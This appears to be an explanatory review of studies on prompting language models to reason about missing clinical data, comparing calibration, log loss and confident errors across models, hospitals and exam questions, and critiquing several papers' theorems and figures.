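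The researchers' conventional baseline needs careful interpretation for the same reason. They predicted each patient's risk with a logistic regression fitted to other patients' data. Its log loss was 0.579 without information about which values were missing and 0.518 with it, and the intervals do not overlap. Knowing which values were missing from these records therefore improved predictions, at least for a simple model that replaces missing values with averages.

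The regression's ECE, however, was 0.307 without that information and 0.276 with it. Errors this large are surprising, because an ordinary logistic regression's average forecast is close to the observed frequency. One likely reason is that the researchers raised every forecast by giving deaths extra weight in the fitting, as analysts often do when an outcome is rare. Qwen3 14B's error of 0.260 is lower than both figures, but a regression without such weights would probably have had a far smaller error.

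### Smaller models lowered the risk and larger ones raised it

Kobayashi and colleagues examined how the open-ended instruction changed each patient's predicted risk. They report that smaller models systematically lowered their estimates, while larger models tended to raise them. In the caption to the same results, however, they describe the smaller models' shifts only as varied. The larger models' tendency to raise estimates appears in every group of patients, whether few or many features were missing.

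The researchers think the models misinterpreted the missing tests, since a missing test at this hospital usually means that the patient looked stable. The larger models raised their risk estimates for stable patients and became more confident about severe cases.

This pattern makes it unlikely that the larger models were hedging, because hedging should have lowered their high estimates. It fits better with a model that treats a missing test as a warning sign, for example because shock could go undetected if lactate wasn't measured.

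The models also probably weren't interpreting individual gaps. A model that treated each missing test as a good or bad sign would usually change its forecast more for a patient with ten missing tests than for a patient with two. A similar shift in both groups looks more like a general reaction to the instruction. The second step may simply give a model more room to list what could be wrong with an emergency patient. The control prompt with an unrelated second step would test this too, since inflation under that prompt could not come from beliefs about missing data.

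However, the researchers found that the effect on log loss varied widely from patient to patient. Even a uniform increase in predicted risk of death would cause such variation, because it improves the log loss for patients who die and worsens it for those who survive. The variation alone therefore does not show that the models were picking out the right patients.

Models can also explain missing tests sensibly without changing their forecasts much. In a sample answer from the first study, GPT-OSS 20B inferred from a 42-year-old patient's missing lactate and blood gas results that the doctors did not suspect severe sepsis or shock and that the patient was probably not in respiratory distress. Its forecasts of a long stay nevertheless remained between 30% and 35%. A plausible explanation of the missing tests is therefore poor evidence that their absence affected the forecast.

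The idea that a missing test signals stability is only a rule of thumb. In the first study's logistic regression for deaths, a missing bicarbonate result had a coefficient of −1.93, which means lower risk, while a missing oxygen saturation result had a coefficient of +1.05, which means higher risk. The sign for a single test can also mislead. A missing red cell count had a coefficient of −2.44 and a missing hematocrit had one of +0.94, but both values come from the same blood count and usually go missing together. The two coefficients then partly cancel, so the positive one doesn't show that patients with a missing hematocrit are at higher risk.

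The rule can also fail among the sickest patients. In cardiogenic shock, the heart pumps too little blood to supply the body, so doctors have strong reason to measure lactate. *First-day lactate trajectories and subsequent in-hospital mortality in cardiogenic shock* covers 2,922 such patients in MIMIC-IV. Of those with at least two lactate tests in the first 24 hours, 38.7% died in hospital, compared with 36.4% of those with one or none. That difference is about as large as its standard error, so the amount of testing was almost no help in predicting survival.

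Part of the reason may be that some patients died before anyone could repeat the test. Within the first 24 hours, 46 of the 410 patients with a single lactate test died (11%), compared with 157 of the 2,181 with two or more (7%). A forecaster reassured by the lack of a second test would have been wrong about these patients. Some patients in a coronary care unit are in shock and others are recovering from a routine procedure, so how to interpret a missing lactate depends on the rest of the record. But the larger models raised their estimates for all groups of patients, which suits neither kind of patient well when forecasts are already several times the death rate.

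### The conflict over model size

The first study's regression suggested better calibration for larger models under the instruction, though none of its estimates for model size was significant. The second study shows the opposite trend. A straight line fitted to the changes in ECE for the four Qwen3 models rises by about 0.04 for each doubling of model size, with a standard error of about 0.01 if we take the published intervals at face value and treat the estimates as independent. Without the 4B model, the slope is still about 0.03 per doubling, roughly twice its standard error. Calibration also worsened for the two Gemma models, which have 27 billion parameters each.

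In coronary care, only the smallest model showed a clear gain. This fits poorly with both the regression and the theory in the first study. Kobayashi and colleagues had expected larger models to make smaller errors in using the prompt, and they wrote that extra instructions compromised the smaller models.

Chance is a good explanation for the first study's side of the disagreement, because its estimates for model size were too imprecise to establish that larger models forecast deaths better when they reason about missing data. Chance explains the Qwen3 trend in the second study less well, but four models from one company are weak evidence for a general rule.

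The choice of models probably matters too. The clearest gain came in the second study from Qwen3 4B, which is smaller than any model in the first. The second study did not include GPT-5 or the GPT-OSS, Llama and Mistral models, so it could not have reproduced the first study's slight advantage for larger models if that came from GPT-OSS 120B or GPT-5. Where their models overlap, the two studies agree better than their summaries suggest. The instruction raised Qwen3 14B's ECE in both, although the rise in the second was small and uncertain. Size alone does not determine the effect, since Gemma lost twice as much as the larger Qwen3 32B.

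The differences between model sizes may also reflect how high each model's forecasts were to begin with. Qwen3 4B started with by far the largest error and had the most to gain from lower estimates. This can't be the full explanation, because Gemma and Qwen3 8B started with similar errors, 0.317 and 0.328, and only Gemma got much worse.

The second study also leaves out length of stay, the outcome for which the first study's hint of an advantage for larger models was strongest. A missing test may be easier to connect with a short stay than with survival, which would also fit GPT-OSS 20B's mixed results. The patients in coronary care were also more uniformly ill, and their records contained bedside measurements such as heart rate and blood pressure. A missing test adds less information when the record already reveals more about a patient's condition, so interpreting the gap correctly could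 help less.

Another possible explanation is the difference in prompts. If larger models benefit more from reasoning at length, some of their apparent advantage in the first study was unrelated to missing data, and that part would disappear once every prompt required a step-by-step analysis. No published comparison tests this. The most direct test would be to run both sets of prompts with the same models on the same patients.

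The best supported of these explanations are imprecision in the first study and the different choice of models. With these in mind, the evidence for deaths looks less contradictory. In both studies the open-ended instruction tended to worsen calibration, except for a very small model with extremely high forecasts. The harm also depended on the rest of the prompt. When the prompt included 50 solved cases, the instruction raised the 32B model's ECE by only 0.008. The second study tested no models above 32 billion parameters, so its trend may not hold for much larger ones.

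### The second decomposition

To explain why prompts help or harm, Kobayashi and colleagues again split a model's error into parts. Let p\* be the true probability given the record and its gaps, q the model's forecast under a particular prompt, and q\* the best forecast, on average, that any prompt could get from the model. Their theorem states

E[KL(p\* ‖ q)] = E[KL(p\* ‖ q\*)] + E[KL(q\* ‖ q)]

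where E is an average over patients and over the solved cases that a prompt may contain. The left side is the model's extra log loss. The researchers call the split a decomposition into bias and variance. Bias is the error that remains even with the best prompt, and variance is the distance between that best forecast and the one the model gave.

The proof correctly splits log(p\*/q) into log(p\*/q\*) + log(q\*/q) and averages both parts over patients' outcomes. Since outcomes follow p\*, the average of log(p\*/q\*) is KL(p\* ‖ q\*), as the theorem requires. The proof then replaces the average of log(q\*/q) with KL(q\* ‖ q). But KL(q\* ‖ q) averages over outcomes that follow q\*, the best reachable forecast, rather than p\*, so the replacement is not valid for every set of reachable forecasts.

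Suppose, for example, that every patient's true risk is 12% and that a model can predict only 5%, 20% or 40%, depending on the prompt. The 20% prediction has the lowest log loss, but it is still 8 percentage points too high.

| Stated risk | Actual extra log loss | Bias plus variance, according to the theorem |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.023 | 0.023 |
| 40% | 0.193 | 0.023 + 0.092 = 0.114 |
| 5% | 0.038 | 0.023 + 0.140 = 0.162 |

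(The sums use unrounded figures.) The theorem gives too low an error for the 40% forecast and too high an error for the 5% forecast. It also puts the two errors in the wrong order, so someone who used it to choose between the two prompts would pick the worse one.

The equation holds if some prompt leads the model to the true probabilities, because q\* then equals p\* and the two averages are equal. It also holds for some sets of forecasts, such as all the logistic regressions on a fixed list of inputs, provided that a best one exists. There is no reason to think that the forecasts a language model gives under different prompts form such a set.

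The equation is always true if we leave the second part as the average of log(q\*/q) over actual outcomes. That part then measures how much worse the model did than with its best prompt. In the example, it is 0.170 for the 40% forecast. "Variance" would be a misleading name for it, because a model that raises every patient's predicted risk by ten points in every answer may have a large error of this kind even though the increase never varies.

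None of this affects the measured results. The researchers define the gain from an instruction as the log loss without it minus the log loss with it, which they can compute without knowing p\* or q\*. Compared with markers only, the gain from the open-ended instruction was −0.171 for Gemma and −0.114 for MedGemma. The researchers cannot use the decomposition to attribute these increases in log loss to bias or variance, because nobody has measured the best forecast that either model could give.

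The appendix adds an argument that an instruction might help because fixing it narrows the set of forecasts a model can give. By a standard bound in learning theory, a learner that chooses from a narrower set needs fewer examples to get close to the best forecast in it. The researchers assume that a model with solved cases in its prompt behaves like such a learner, and they acknowledge that a wrong instruction can exclude the best forecast. But fixing any sentence, even an irrelevant one, narrows the set or leaves it unchanged. The bound also depends on the number of solved cases and is meaningless when there are none, so it gives no reason to expect a gain from the open-ended instruction in a zero-shot prompt.

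## Telling models what a missing test means

In coronary care, the larger models raised their risk estimates when given the open-ended instruction, which does not say what a missing test means. The directional instruction tells models to treat a missing test as protective. Kobayashi and colleagues tested it with the same six models and 500 patients. The table shows the zero-shot ECE, with 95% confidence intervals for the directional instruction.

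| Model | Markers only | Directional instruction | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 0.539 | 0.446 (0.421–0.472) | −0.093 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.328 | 0.245 (0.216–0.272) | −0.083 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.260 | 0.177 (0.149–0.202) | −0.083 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.285 | 0.225 (0.197–0.253) | −0.060 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.317 | 0.237 (0.210–0.263) | −0.080 |
| MedGemma 27B | 0.340 | 0.310 (0.281–0.338) | −0.030 |

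Calibration improved for all six models, and for all but MedGemma the interval lies entirely below the one for markers alone. Model size made little difference.

The change is more striking when compared with the open-ended instruction, which had made the larger models' calibration worse. Switching from that instruction to the directional one lowered Gemma's ECE by 0.18 and Qwen3 32B's by 0.11. For Qwen3 4B the difference was only 0.024, which could be noise. That model had probably already lowered its estimates without a hint. The larger models could evidently use a statement about missing tests that they had not worked out themselves.

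Log loss also improved. Gemma's fell from 0.617 with markers only to 0.516, about the same as the 0.518 of the researchers' logistic regression with missingness markers. MedGemma's fell from 0.649 to 0.595. Four of the six models also had a lower ECE than that regression, but its ECE of 0.276 was easy to beat because its forecasts were probably far too high for unrelated reasons.

### Better forecasts or only lower ones

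These models greatly overestimated the risk of death, and the instruction lowered their estimates. Any sentence with that effect would have improved their calibration, even one that didn't mention missing tests.

The forecaster from the earlier example gives 50 patients a 40% risk, and 10 of them die. It gives another 50 a 10% risk, and 2 of them die. Suppose an instruction makes it subtract five percentage points from every forecast. Suppose instead that it looks for missing tests. Of the 50 patients given a 40% risk, 25 have no lactate result, and 2 of those 25 die, compared with 8 of the 25 who had the test. The forecaster lowers its estimate to 30% for the 25 untested patients and changes nothing else.

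| Forecasts | ECE | Log loss | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.130 | 0.393 | 0.69 |
| Five points lower for everyone | 0.080 | 0.362 | 0.69 |
| Ten points lower for the 25 untested patients at 40% | 0.105 | 0.363 | 0.76 |

The indiscriminate change gives the lower ECE, and log loss is nearly the same for both. Only AUROC shows that the second forecaster used the missing tests to tell patients apart. Kobayashi and colleagues reported AUROC in their first study but not in this one.

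How much a general lowering could explain depends on the death rate, which varies across other samples from the same Boston hospital. *MIMIC-III, a freely accessible critical care database* (Johnson, Pollard and colleagues, 2016) describes the predecessor of MIMIC-IV. It reports 817 deaths in 7,258 hospital admissions (11.3%) in which coronary care was the first critical care unit. *Prognostic Performance of Sequential Organ Failure Assessment, Acute Physiology and Chronic Health* (Hwang, Kim and colleagues, 2023) reports that among MIMIC-IV patients with a suspected infection, 452 of the 2,590 in coronary care died (17.5%), which is probably too high a rate for a general sample. The 12.5% rate used earlier, for heart attack patients, lies between the two.

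If the death rate was 12.5% and nearly all of the error was overestimation, Gemma's average forecast fell from about 44% with markers only to 36% with the directional instruction. A forecaster that predicted 44% for every patient and then switched to 36% for all of them would improve its log loss from 0.61 to 0.52, which is very close to what Gemma achieved. The same calculation for MedGemma gives an improvement from 0.64 to 0.60, slightly smaller than the actual one. Using a death rate of 11.3% or 17.5% changes the calculated log losses but barely affects the size of the improvement.

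This check is rough because real forecasts differ from patient to patient, but it shows that lowering all forecasts uniformly could account for most of the gain in both models. The remaining gain of 0.01 to 0.015 is well within the sampling error.

Even with the directional instruction, more than about 21% of the patients would have to have died for Gemma to get a better log loss than predicting the death rate for every patient.

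Errors that run in one direction are common outside hospitals too. *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* reports median calibration errors of 0.24 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.17 for a Llama model across its tasks. When the researchers plotted observed frequencies against stated probabilities, the curve for a task often lay entirely on one side of the line of perfect calibration. If the forecasts for a task are already too low, telling the model to treat missing data as a sign of lower risk would lower them further and worsen calibration, even if the hint were true.

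Recalibration, which involves no reasoning, can reduce calibration error much more than the directional instruction did. When Lee and colleagues recalibrated MedJev's forecasts, ECE fell from 0.19 to 0.027 for long stays and from 0.27 to 0.024 for readmissions, while AUROC did not change. They also found that a correction fitted to one benchmark did not necessarily help on another. An instruction that lowers every forecast has the same weakness, because how much the forecasts should be lowered depends on the outcome and the hospital.

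### Evidence from individual patients

Kobayashi and colleagues argue that the instruction did more than lower every forecast. With the directional instruction, a language model's gains in log loss tended to occur on the same patients as the logistic regression's, whereas with markers alone the two sets of gains had been practically unrelated. The regression learned from hospital data what each missing test implied, so the overlap suggests that the language model was adjusting the right forecasts.

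This is better evidence than the fall in ECE, but lowering every forecast by the same amount can produce the same pattern. In an invented example, 17 of 100 patients who had a lactate test die, as do 7 of 100 who did not. A regression starts by forecasting a 40% risk of death for everyone and, once it has markers, lowers the forecast to 30% for the untested patients only. A language model also starts at 40% but lowers its forecast to 30% for all 200 patients.

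The two sets of gains have a correlation of 0.53. Both forecasters gain on untested patients who survive and lose on untested patients who die, which is enough to correlate their gains. This happens because the regression's markers mostly lower its forecasts. The markers may have mostly lowered its forecasts in the real data too, where adding them also lowered the regression's ECE.

Calculating the correlation separately for survivors and for patients who died would remove most of this effect. In the invented example, the language model's gain is the same for every survivor, so it could not correlate with anything within that group. If the correlation persisted within both groups in the real data, it would be hard to explain unless the model was using the individual gaps to some extent.

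Two changes to the prompts would test the objection more directly. One is to use a control sentence that lowers estimates without mentioning missing data, such as a statement that most patients in the unit survive. If it improved calibration as much as the directional instruction, the hint about tests would be unnecessary. The other is to give the directional instruction with complete records. Its content doesn't apply when nothing is missing, so a lower forecast there would come from its reassuring tone.

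### How well the hint fits the data

Even a model that applied the hint faithfully would make mistakes wherever the hint is false. The logistic regression for deaths in the first Columbia study provides a check on the hint, although it covers a broader group of patients than coronary care. Eight of the ten strongest terms listed by Kobayashi and colleagues are markers for missing entries, and four of these are associated with lower risk and four with higher risk.

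| Missing entry | Coefficient for death |
|---|---|
| Red cell count | −2.44 |
| Bicarbonate | −1.93 |
| Phosphate | −0.78 |
| Magnesium | −0.66 |
| White cell count | +0.61 |
| Race | +0.64 |
| Hematocrit | +0.94 |
| Oxygen saturation | +1.05 |

The hint is better than the even split suggests. The red cell count, hematocrit and white cell count come from the same blood test, and their coefficients add up to −0.89, so missing the entire blood count is associated with a lower risk. The markers for bicarbonate, phosphate and magnesium, all measured in routine blood chemistry, are also associated with a lower risk.

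The two remaining exceptions are race and oxygen saturation. Race is not a test, so a missing value doesn't reflect a doctor's judgment. A clerk may have left the field blank because the patient arrived too ill to answer questions, which would explain the higher risk. The positive coefficient for oxygen saturation is harder to dismiss. It may partly offset negative coefficients for other blood gas values from the same sample, and those coefficients could be just outside the top ten.

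The hint therefore describes whole panels of tests fairly well but some single entries poorly. Its accuracy also depends on the outcome being predicted. In the corresponding regression for long stays, a missing bicarbonate result had a coefficient of +0.86, so patients without one were less likely to die but more likely to stay longer than seven days, other things being equal. Seven of the ten strongest terms for long stays were missing-value markers, and five of those were negative. The most negative, −1.00, was for blood oxygen pressure.

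A hospital could write a more accurate instruction that gives the meaning of each missing test separately, but it would need outcome data from its own patients. With those data, it could also fit a conventional model or recalibrate the language model's forecasts. The directional instruction is most attractive to hospitals without such data, but they can't check whether it is true.

### Adding solved cases

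The few-shot prompts include solved cases, from which a model can learn what a missing test means in that setting. The table gives the ECE of the four Qwen3 models with these prompts.

| Model | Prompt | No cases | 20 cases | 50 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | Markers only | 0.539 | 0.419 | 0.319 |
| | Open-ended | 0.470 | 0.264 | 0.157 |
| | Directional | 0.446 | 0.248 | 0.145 |
| Qwen3 8B | Markers only | 0.328 | 0.406 | 0.321 |
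| | Open-ended | 0.316 | 0.363 | 0.284 |
| | Directional | 0.245 | 0.321 | 0.255 |
| Qwen3 14B | Markers only | 0.260 | 0.330 | 0.268 |
| | Open-ended | 0.283 | 0.371 | 0.287 |
| | Directional | 0.177 | 0.291 | 0.239 |
| Qwen3 32B | Markers only | 0.285 | 0.301 | 0.272 |
| | Open-ended | 0.336 | 0.307 | 0.280 |
| | Directional | 0.225 | 0.231 | 0.206 |

Qwen3 4B, the smallest model, had the worst calibration in the study, but with 50 cases and the directional instruction its calibration error fell to 0.145, the lowest in the table. With the open-ended instruction the error was 0.157, so once the model had the cases, it gained little from being told what a missing test meant.

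An ECE of 0.145 still doesn't show good forecasting. Predicting a 0% chance of death for every patient would give an ECE equal to the death rate, which was probably between 0.11 and 0.175. Those predictions would have infinite log loss, because some of the patients died.

On balance, the cases worsened calibration for the 8B and 14B models. With markers only, adding 20 cases raised the ECE by 0.07 to 0.08, while adding 50 left it about where it was with none. Under the directional instruction, Qwen3 14B was better calibrated with no cases (ECE 0.177) than with 50 (0.239), and the confidence intervals do not overlap. The cases had little effect on the 32B model's calibration, except that they reversed most of the decline caused by the open-ended instruction.

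Kobayashi and colleagues suggested that a good instruction would reduce the number of cases a model needs. The 4B results fit this, because the directional instruction with 20 cases beat markers alone with 50. At 8B and 14B, the instruction worked best with no cases, which does not follow from their suggestion.

Chance in the choice of cases may partly explain why prompts with 20 cases did worse than prompts with none. If 12.5% of patients die and the researchers draw cases at random, 20 cases contain two or three deaths on average. About one prompt in 14 would contain no deaths, and about one in ten would contain five or more, which implies a death rate of at least 25%. A model that estimates the local death rate from such a sample can be badly wrong. Samples of 50 cases are more reliable because they contain about six deaths on average and almost always include at least one.

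### Confidence learned from too few cases

Even 50 cases provide little evidence about any single test. Suppose that 25 of the 50 patients in a prompt have no lactate result and that their true risk of death is 7%. All 25 will have survived in about one prompt in six. A model following the prompt's instruction to look for local patterns could then predict that patients without a lactate test are almost certain to live. If it gives such a patient a 1% risk and the patient dies, the log loss is 4.6, compared with 2.7 for a forecast of 7%.

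Kobayashi and colleagues observed this kind of error when they gave models 50 cases. The larger models became overconfident about some patients, assigning low risks to people who went on to die. The researchers attribute this to a lack of regularization when models learn from cases in a prompt. In a regression, regularization is a penalty that keeps coefficients small unless the data strongly support large ones, so a run of 25 survivors moves the predicted risk of death only part of the way toward zero. A language model given the same cases has no comparable limit on how far its prediction moves.

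ECE can hide this problem. When most forecasts are too high, a change that lowers many of them reduces ECE, even if it gives a few patients who will die a predicted risk near zero. Those patients have little effect on ECE because there are few of them, but a clinic would care about them most.

The researchers also found that the effect of the cases differed considerably between patients who died and patients who survived. They take this as a sign that the larger models used the cases to judge patients individually rather than adjusting every forecast in the same way. But a uniform adjustment could produce a similar difference. If a model halved the odds of death for everyone, a forecast of 60% would fall by 17 points and one of 10% by 5. Patients who die tend to have higher initial forecasts, so their forecasts would fall further even if the model treated everyone alike.

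### When the reasons for missing tests change

A directional instruction describes how doctors in one place decided whom to test. Groenwold's simulation shows what can go wrong when those decisions change after a model is in use.

Each of his simulated patients has a measurable predictor P, such as cholesterol, and a risk factor U that never appears in the record. Both lie between 0 and 1. The chance of the outcome, Y, and the chance that P is missing are

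P(Y = 1) = 1 / (1 + exp(5 − 3P − 5U))

P(missing) = 1 / (1 + exp(−3 + 2P + 2U + 4PU))

A patient with 0.2 on both has a 3% risk of the outcome and an 88% chance that P is missing. A patient with 0.8 on both has an 80% risk and a 6% chance that P is missing. Doctors in this world are more likely to test higher-risk patients, as the directional instruction assumes.

Groenwold fitted a regression with a marker for missing values to these patients, then applied it to 20,000 new patients under four conditions. The table shows the average error, calculated as the forecast minus the true risk, in percentage points.

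| Who has a missing value among the new patients | AUROC | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly low-risk patients, as before | 0.70 | −0.4 |
| Nobody | 0.66 | +10.4 |
| A random half | 0.54 | −2.4 |
| Everybody | 0.50 | −15.1 |

The model had learned to predict a risk of about 20% when a test result is missing. If no patients have been tested, it predicts that risk for all of them, although about a third will have the outcome. If all patients have been tested, it overestimates their risk, because it had learned to associate having the test with being ill.

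The errors in the third condition are the easiest to miss. Forecasts are about 15 points too low for patients with a missing value and 10 points too high for the others. These errors nearly cancel, so the average forecast looks almost right even though the model has lost most of its ability to rank patients. A hospital that compared only the average forecast with the overall death rate would probably not notice the problem.

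Groenwold also tried multiple imputation, which fills in missing values with plausible guesses and leaves no marker. Its AUROC was 0.62 under the original pattern of missing values, worse than the marker's, and 0.66 when values were missing at random, better than the marker's. The 0.66 matches the reference model with no missing values, which is suspiciously good when half the values are gone. His imputations used the outcome, and if they did so for the new patients too, the predictions relied on information that no clinic would have in advance.

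The same danger applies to a language model with a directional instruction. In the invented lactate example, an untested patient has a 7% risk as long as doctors skip the test for people who look well. If the laboratory's analyzer breaks and nobody gets a result, the right forecast for similar patients is 12%, but the prompt would still describe every missing result as a doctor's judgment that the patient is stable. The hospital can delete that instruction more easily than it can refit a regression, but only if someone remembers that the prompt contains it.

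The forecasts can also change the testing practice they rely on. Groenwold expects this to depend on whether doctors can see which predictors the model uses. If a system runs inside the electronic record and only flags high-risk patients, staff may not know its inputs and may go on ordering tests as before. A printed score chart shows them the predictors, so they are likely to measure those more often.

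The hint may be false outside a hospital. In their first study, Kobayashi and colleagues give the example of a patient who asks a chatbot about a blood test but types in only some of the results, perhaps because the others were hard to understand. The laboratory did measure the missing values, and some could be abnormal. A model told to treat missing values as protective would then be reassured by the absence of an abnormal result.

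## Warning models that exam questions may be incomplete

The Columbia instructions directed models to the missing values in a patient's record. A simpler prompt only warns the model that something may be missing. Tahermazandarani and colleagues gave five models their 500 exam questions from the MedMCQA collection, once without a warning and once with each of their three warnings.

Calibration here concerns the model's confidence in the option it picked. The table compares results with no warning and with the strongest warning. Confident errors are wrong answers with a stated confidence of about 80% or more, and the table gives them as a share of all 500 questions.

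| Model | ECE | Average confidence | Accuracy | Confident errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.119 → 0.079 | 90.9% → 89.5% | 78.4% → 80.4% | 18.0% → 13.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.193 → 0.176 | 90.1% → 86.0% | 70.6% → 68.2% | 24.8% → 16.2% |
| GPT-5 | 0.040 → 0.048 | 80.9% → 79.8% | 82.8% → 83.6% | 3.4% → 2.8% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.171 → 0.148 | 90.8% → 89.5% | 75.0% → 75.0% | 22.2% → 21.2% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.489 → 0.473 | 98.7% → 97.1% | 49.8% → 49.6% | 49.8% → 49.2% |

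Calibration improved slightly for four of the five models. GPT-5 was already a little underconfident, so lowering its confidence did not help, and its ECE rose slightly.

The difference between GPT-4o's average confidence and its accuracy shrank by 3.4 points, and 2.0 of those came from ten additional correct answers. If more than about 25 of its answers changed between right and wrong, a net gain of ten could easily be chance. GPT-4o-mini lowered its confidence more than any other model, but it also got 12 more questions wrong, which canceled much of the benefit.

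### Fewer confident errors

The clearest change was in GPT-4o-mini's confident errors, which fell from 124 to 81. Even if we treat the two sets of answers as independent, that fall is more than three times its standard error. Without a warning, 84% of the model's wrong answers were confident, compared with 51% under the strongest warning. About two thirds of the drop came with the strongest warning, the only one with an instruction to answer cautiously. GPT-4o's confident errors fell mostly under the mildest warning, so stronger wording did not consistently work better.

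The number of confident errors can fall sharply while ECE barely changes. A model that lowers its confidence in a wrong answer from 85% to 75% is still far too confident, but that answer no longer counts as a confident error. The researchers do not report how often confidence in correct answers also dropped below 80%. If it did so just as often, the warning lowered GPT-4o-mini's confidence in general without making its mistakes easier to spot.

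Tahermazandarani and colleagues conclude that the warnings did not meaningfully reduce the models' confidence or improve their behavior. That is fair for Mistral, which stayed 97% confident while getting half the questions wrong. GPT-4o-mini also remained badly overconfident, by about 18 points, but it made fewer confident errors when warned, which the researchers overlook. They also report no significance test of the warnings' effect.

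They write in their abstract that accuracy falls as uncertainty increases and that confident errors rise substantially, but this fits only their other experiment, in which they removed the correct answers. With the strongest warning, all five models made fewer confident errors than without it, and no model's accuracy changed by more than 2.4 points.

Some of the published ECE values are also impossible. ECE can never be smaller than the difference between average confidence and accuracy, because errors in opposite directions cancel in that difference but not in ECE. If wₖ is the share of answers in bin k,

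ECE = Σₖ wₖ |confidenceₖ − accuracyₖ| ≥ |average confidence − accuracy|

ECE can't be smaller than the difference, but with the strongest warning, GPT-4o's published ECE is 0.079 and its difference is 0.091. Ten of the 20 published values break this rule, though rounding could explain one of them. The difference is a safer measure, and GPT-4o's fell from 0.125 to 0.091. The mistakes therefore affect the size of the improvement more than its direction.

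### The questions were complete

The experiment's main limitation is that the researchers removed nothing from the questions, so a model that ignored the warnings was not necessarily wrong.

MedMCQA questions are short, averaging about 13 tokens. Pal, Umapathi and Sankarasubbu (2022) excluded questions without a best answer and questions that depended on images or tables, so that the rest could be answered from their text alone. In a sample of the answers, 22% were names of drugs or medicines and 11% concerned doses. A question about the usual dose of a drug may not involve a patient, in which case there is no medical history that could be incomplete.

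A well-calibrated model that can correctly give the usual dose should not change its confidence after a false warning. An overconfident model would benefit from lowering its confidence, but, as with the directional instruction, any other remark that lowered it by the same amount would help just as much. The experiment therefore measures how easily a warning changes a model's confidence, but it cannot show whether that confidence responds to a real loss of information.

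A short caution can have a large effect when the prompt contains a problem. In *Multi-model assurance analysis showing large language models are highly vulnerable*, Omar, Sorin and colleagues (2025) added made-up details to clinical cases, such as nonexistent syndromes and laboratory tests. GPT-4o treated the made-up details as real in 53% of cases by default and in 23% after the researchers added a one-line caution, according to Medical Economics (2025). The researchers measured false statements, not calibration, and they tested false information rather than missing information. Still, the result makes it less likely that GPT-4o ignores short cautions.

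### A warning is not an instruction to reason

In the second Columbia study, Kobayashi and colleagues had the model write out its analysis of the missing features before giving a probability. A language model produces each token based on the text before it, so what it writes about a missing lactate test can influence the probability it gives.

Tahermazandarani and colleagues asked only for an answer and a confidence score. Their middle warning tells the model to consider possible uncertainty before answering, but the response format has no space for that reasoning. GPT-4o-mini does not reason in hidden text first, so it had to take the warning into account while producing the answer. GPT-5 does reason before it responds and may have considered the warning then, but the published results do not show whether it did.

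The warnings also don't identify a particular gap, so a model can do little with them except lower its confidence, whereas reasoning about a specific missing test could raise or lower an estimate. Weak results for warnings are therefore poor evidence about whether telling a model to reason about missing data improves calibration.

A direct comparison could use the same 500 questions with a decisive fact removed from half of them. One prompt would contain the warning, and the other would have the model list what is missing before stating its confidence, much as Walters and colleagues had people do. A good prompt would lower confidence mainly on the incomplete questions. The comparison would also need to control for length.

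### Removing the correct answer

In their other experiment, Tahermazandarani and colleagues replaced the correct option with "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer". They counted this option as correct and called choosing it abstention. They called any other choice a hallucination.

| Model | Abstained | Average confidence, correct option listed | Average confidence, correct option removed | Confident errors after removal |
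|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 38.2% | 90.9% | 86.3% | 42.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 36.8% | 90.1% | 87.1% | 42.4% |
| Mistral 7B | 23.8% | 98.7% | 99.8% | 76.0% |
| GPT-5 | 19.2% | 80.9% | 69.1% | 18.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | 15.6% | 90.8% | 97.0% | 82.8% |

All five models chose one of the wrong options most of the time. GPT-5 did so on 81% of the questions, but its average confidence was 12 points lower than in the ordinary test, and it made the fewest confident errors. It seems to have responded to the lack of a correct option mostly by lowering its confidence, while GPT-4o more often abstained.

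Not knowing the answers does not explain GPT-5's choices, because it had answered 82.8% of the questions correctly when the correct option was listed. Even if it chose a wrong option for every question it had missed, it must also have chosen one for at least 77% of the questions it had answered correctly.

When a model abstains, its confidence score could reflect either how sure it is that the information is insufficient or how unsure it is about the medical answer. GPT-5's ECE in this experiment was 0.600, while its average confidence exceeded its accuracy by only 0.499. The ECE can be larger than that gap only if some groups of answers were underconfident. These may have been abstentions with low confidence scores that reflected uncertainty about the medical answer.

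For the models other than GPT-5, the researchers also calculated the token probability of the chosen option. Llama's averaged 28%, barely above the 25% expected if it had no preference among the four options, yet its stated confidence averaged 97%. Either Llama had almost no preference, or the researchers read the probabilities at the wrong point in its response. For GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, the two measures were within about four percentage points of each other.

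Llama's other figures are inconsistent. By definition, every answer in this experiment is either an abstention or a hallucination, but Llama's published rates of 15.6% and 79.8% add to only 95.4%. Its rate of confident errors, 82.8%, is also higher than its hallucination rate, although every confident error should be a hallucination. Unreadable answers could explain both problems if the researchers counted them as errors in one calculation and left them out of the other.

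The published significance tests also seem to belong to this experiment. Tahermazandarani and colleagues present them as comparisons of accuracy and report no significant difference between GPT-5 and Mistral (p = 0.077). But GPT-5 scored about 83% on the ordinary questions and Mistral 50%, a gap far too large to give that p-value with 500 questions. The two models' abstention rates, 19.2% and 23.8%, fit the p-value well.

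### A missing option is not missing evidence

The researchers intended this experiment to represent cases in which a doctor lacks the evidence for a diagnosis, but the questions still contained all their original information. Suppose a question asks which vitamin deficiency causes scurvy and offers vitamin A, vitamin D, vitamin K and "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer". The last option counts as correct, but it is as false as the other three, because anyone who knows that scurvy is caused by a lack of vitamin C needs no more information to answer.

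When a question asks for the best of several options and the most likely diagnosis is removed, the next most likely one becomes a defensible answer. *None of the Above, Less of the Right* (2025) therefore selected questions in which "None of the above" could replace the correct option, favoring those with definite, verifiable answers. Tahermazandarani and colleagues describe no such check.

*Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA* (Kim and Jung, 2026) avoided much of this difficulty by using 1,118 mathematics questions. Kim and Jung removed the correct option, filtered out questions in which another option might still be valid, and let the models abstain. For each model, they analyzed the questions it had answered correctly in every run when the correct option was listed. All prompts described a penalty for wrong choices, and some added an instruction about when to abstain. The table shows how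 often the models chose a wrong option.

| Model | Penalty only | Abstain if unsure | Abstain if no option is correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 23.5% | 21.5% | 12.8% |
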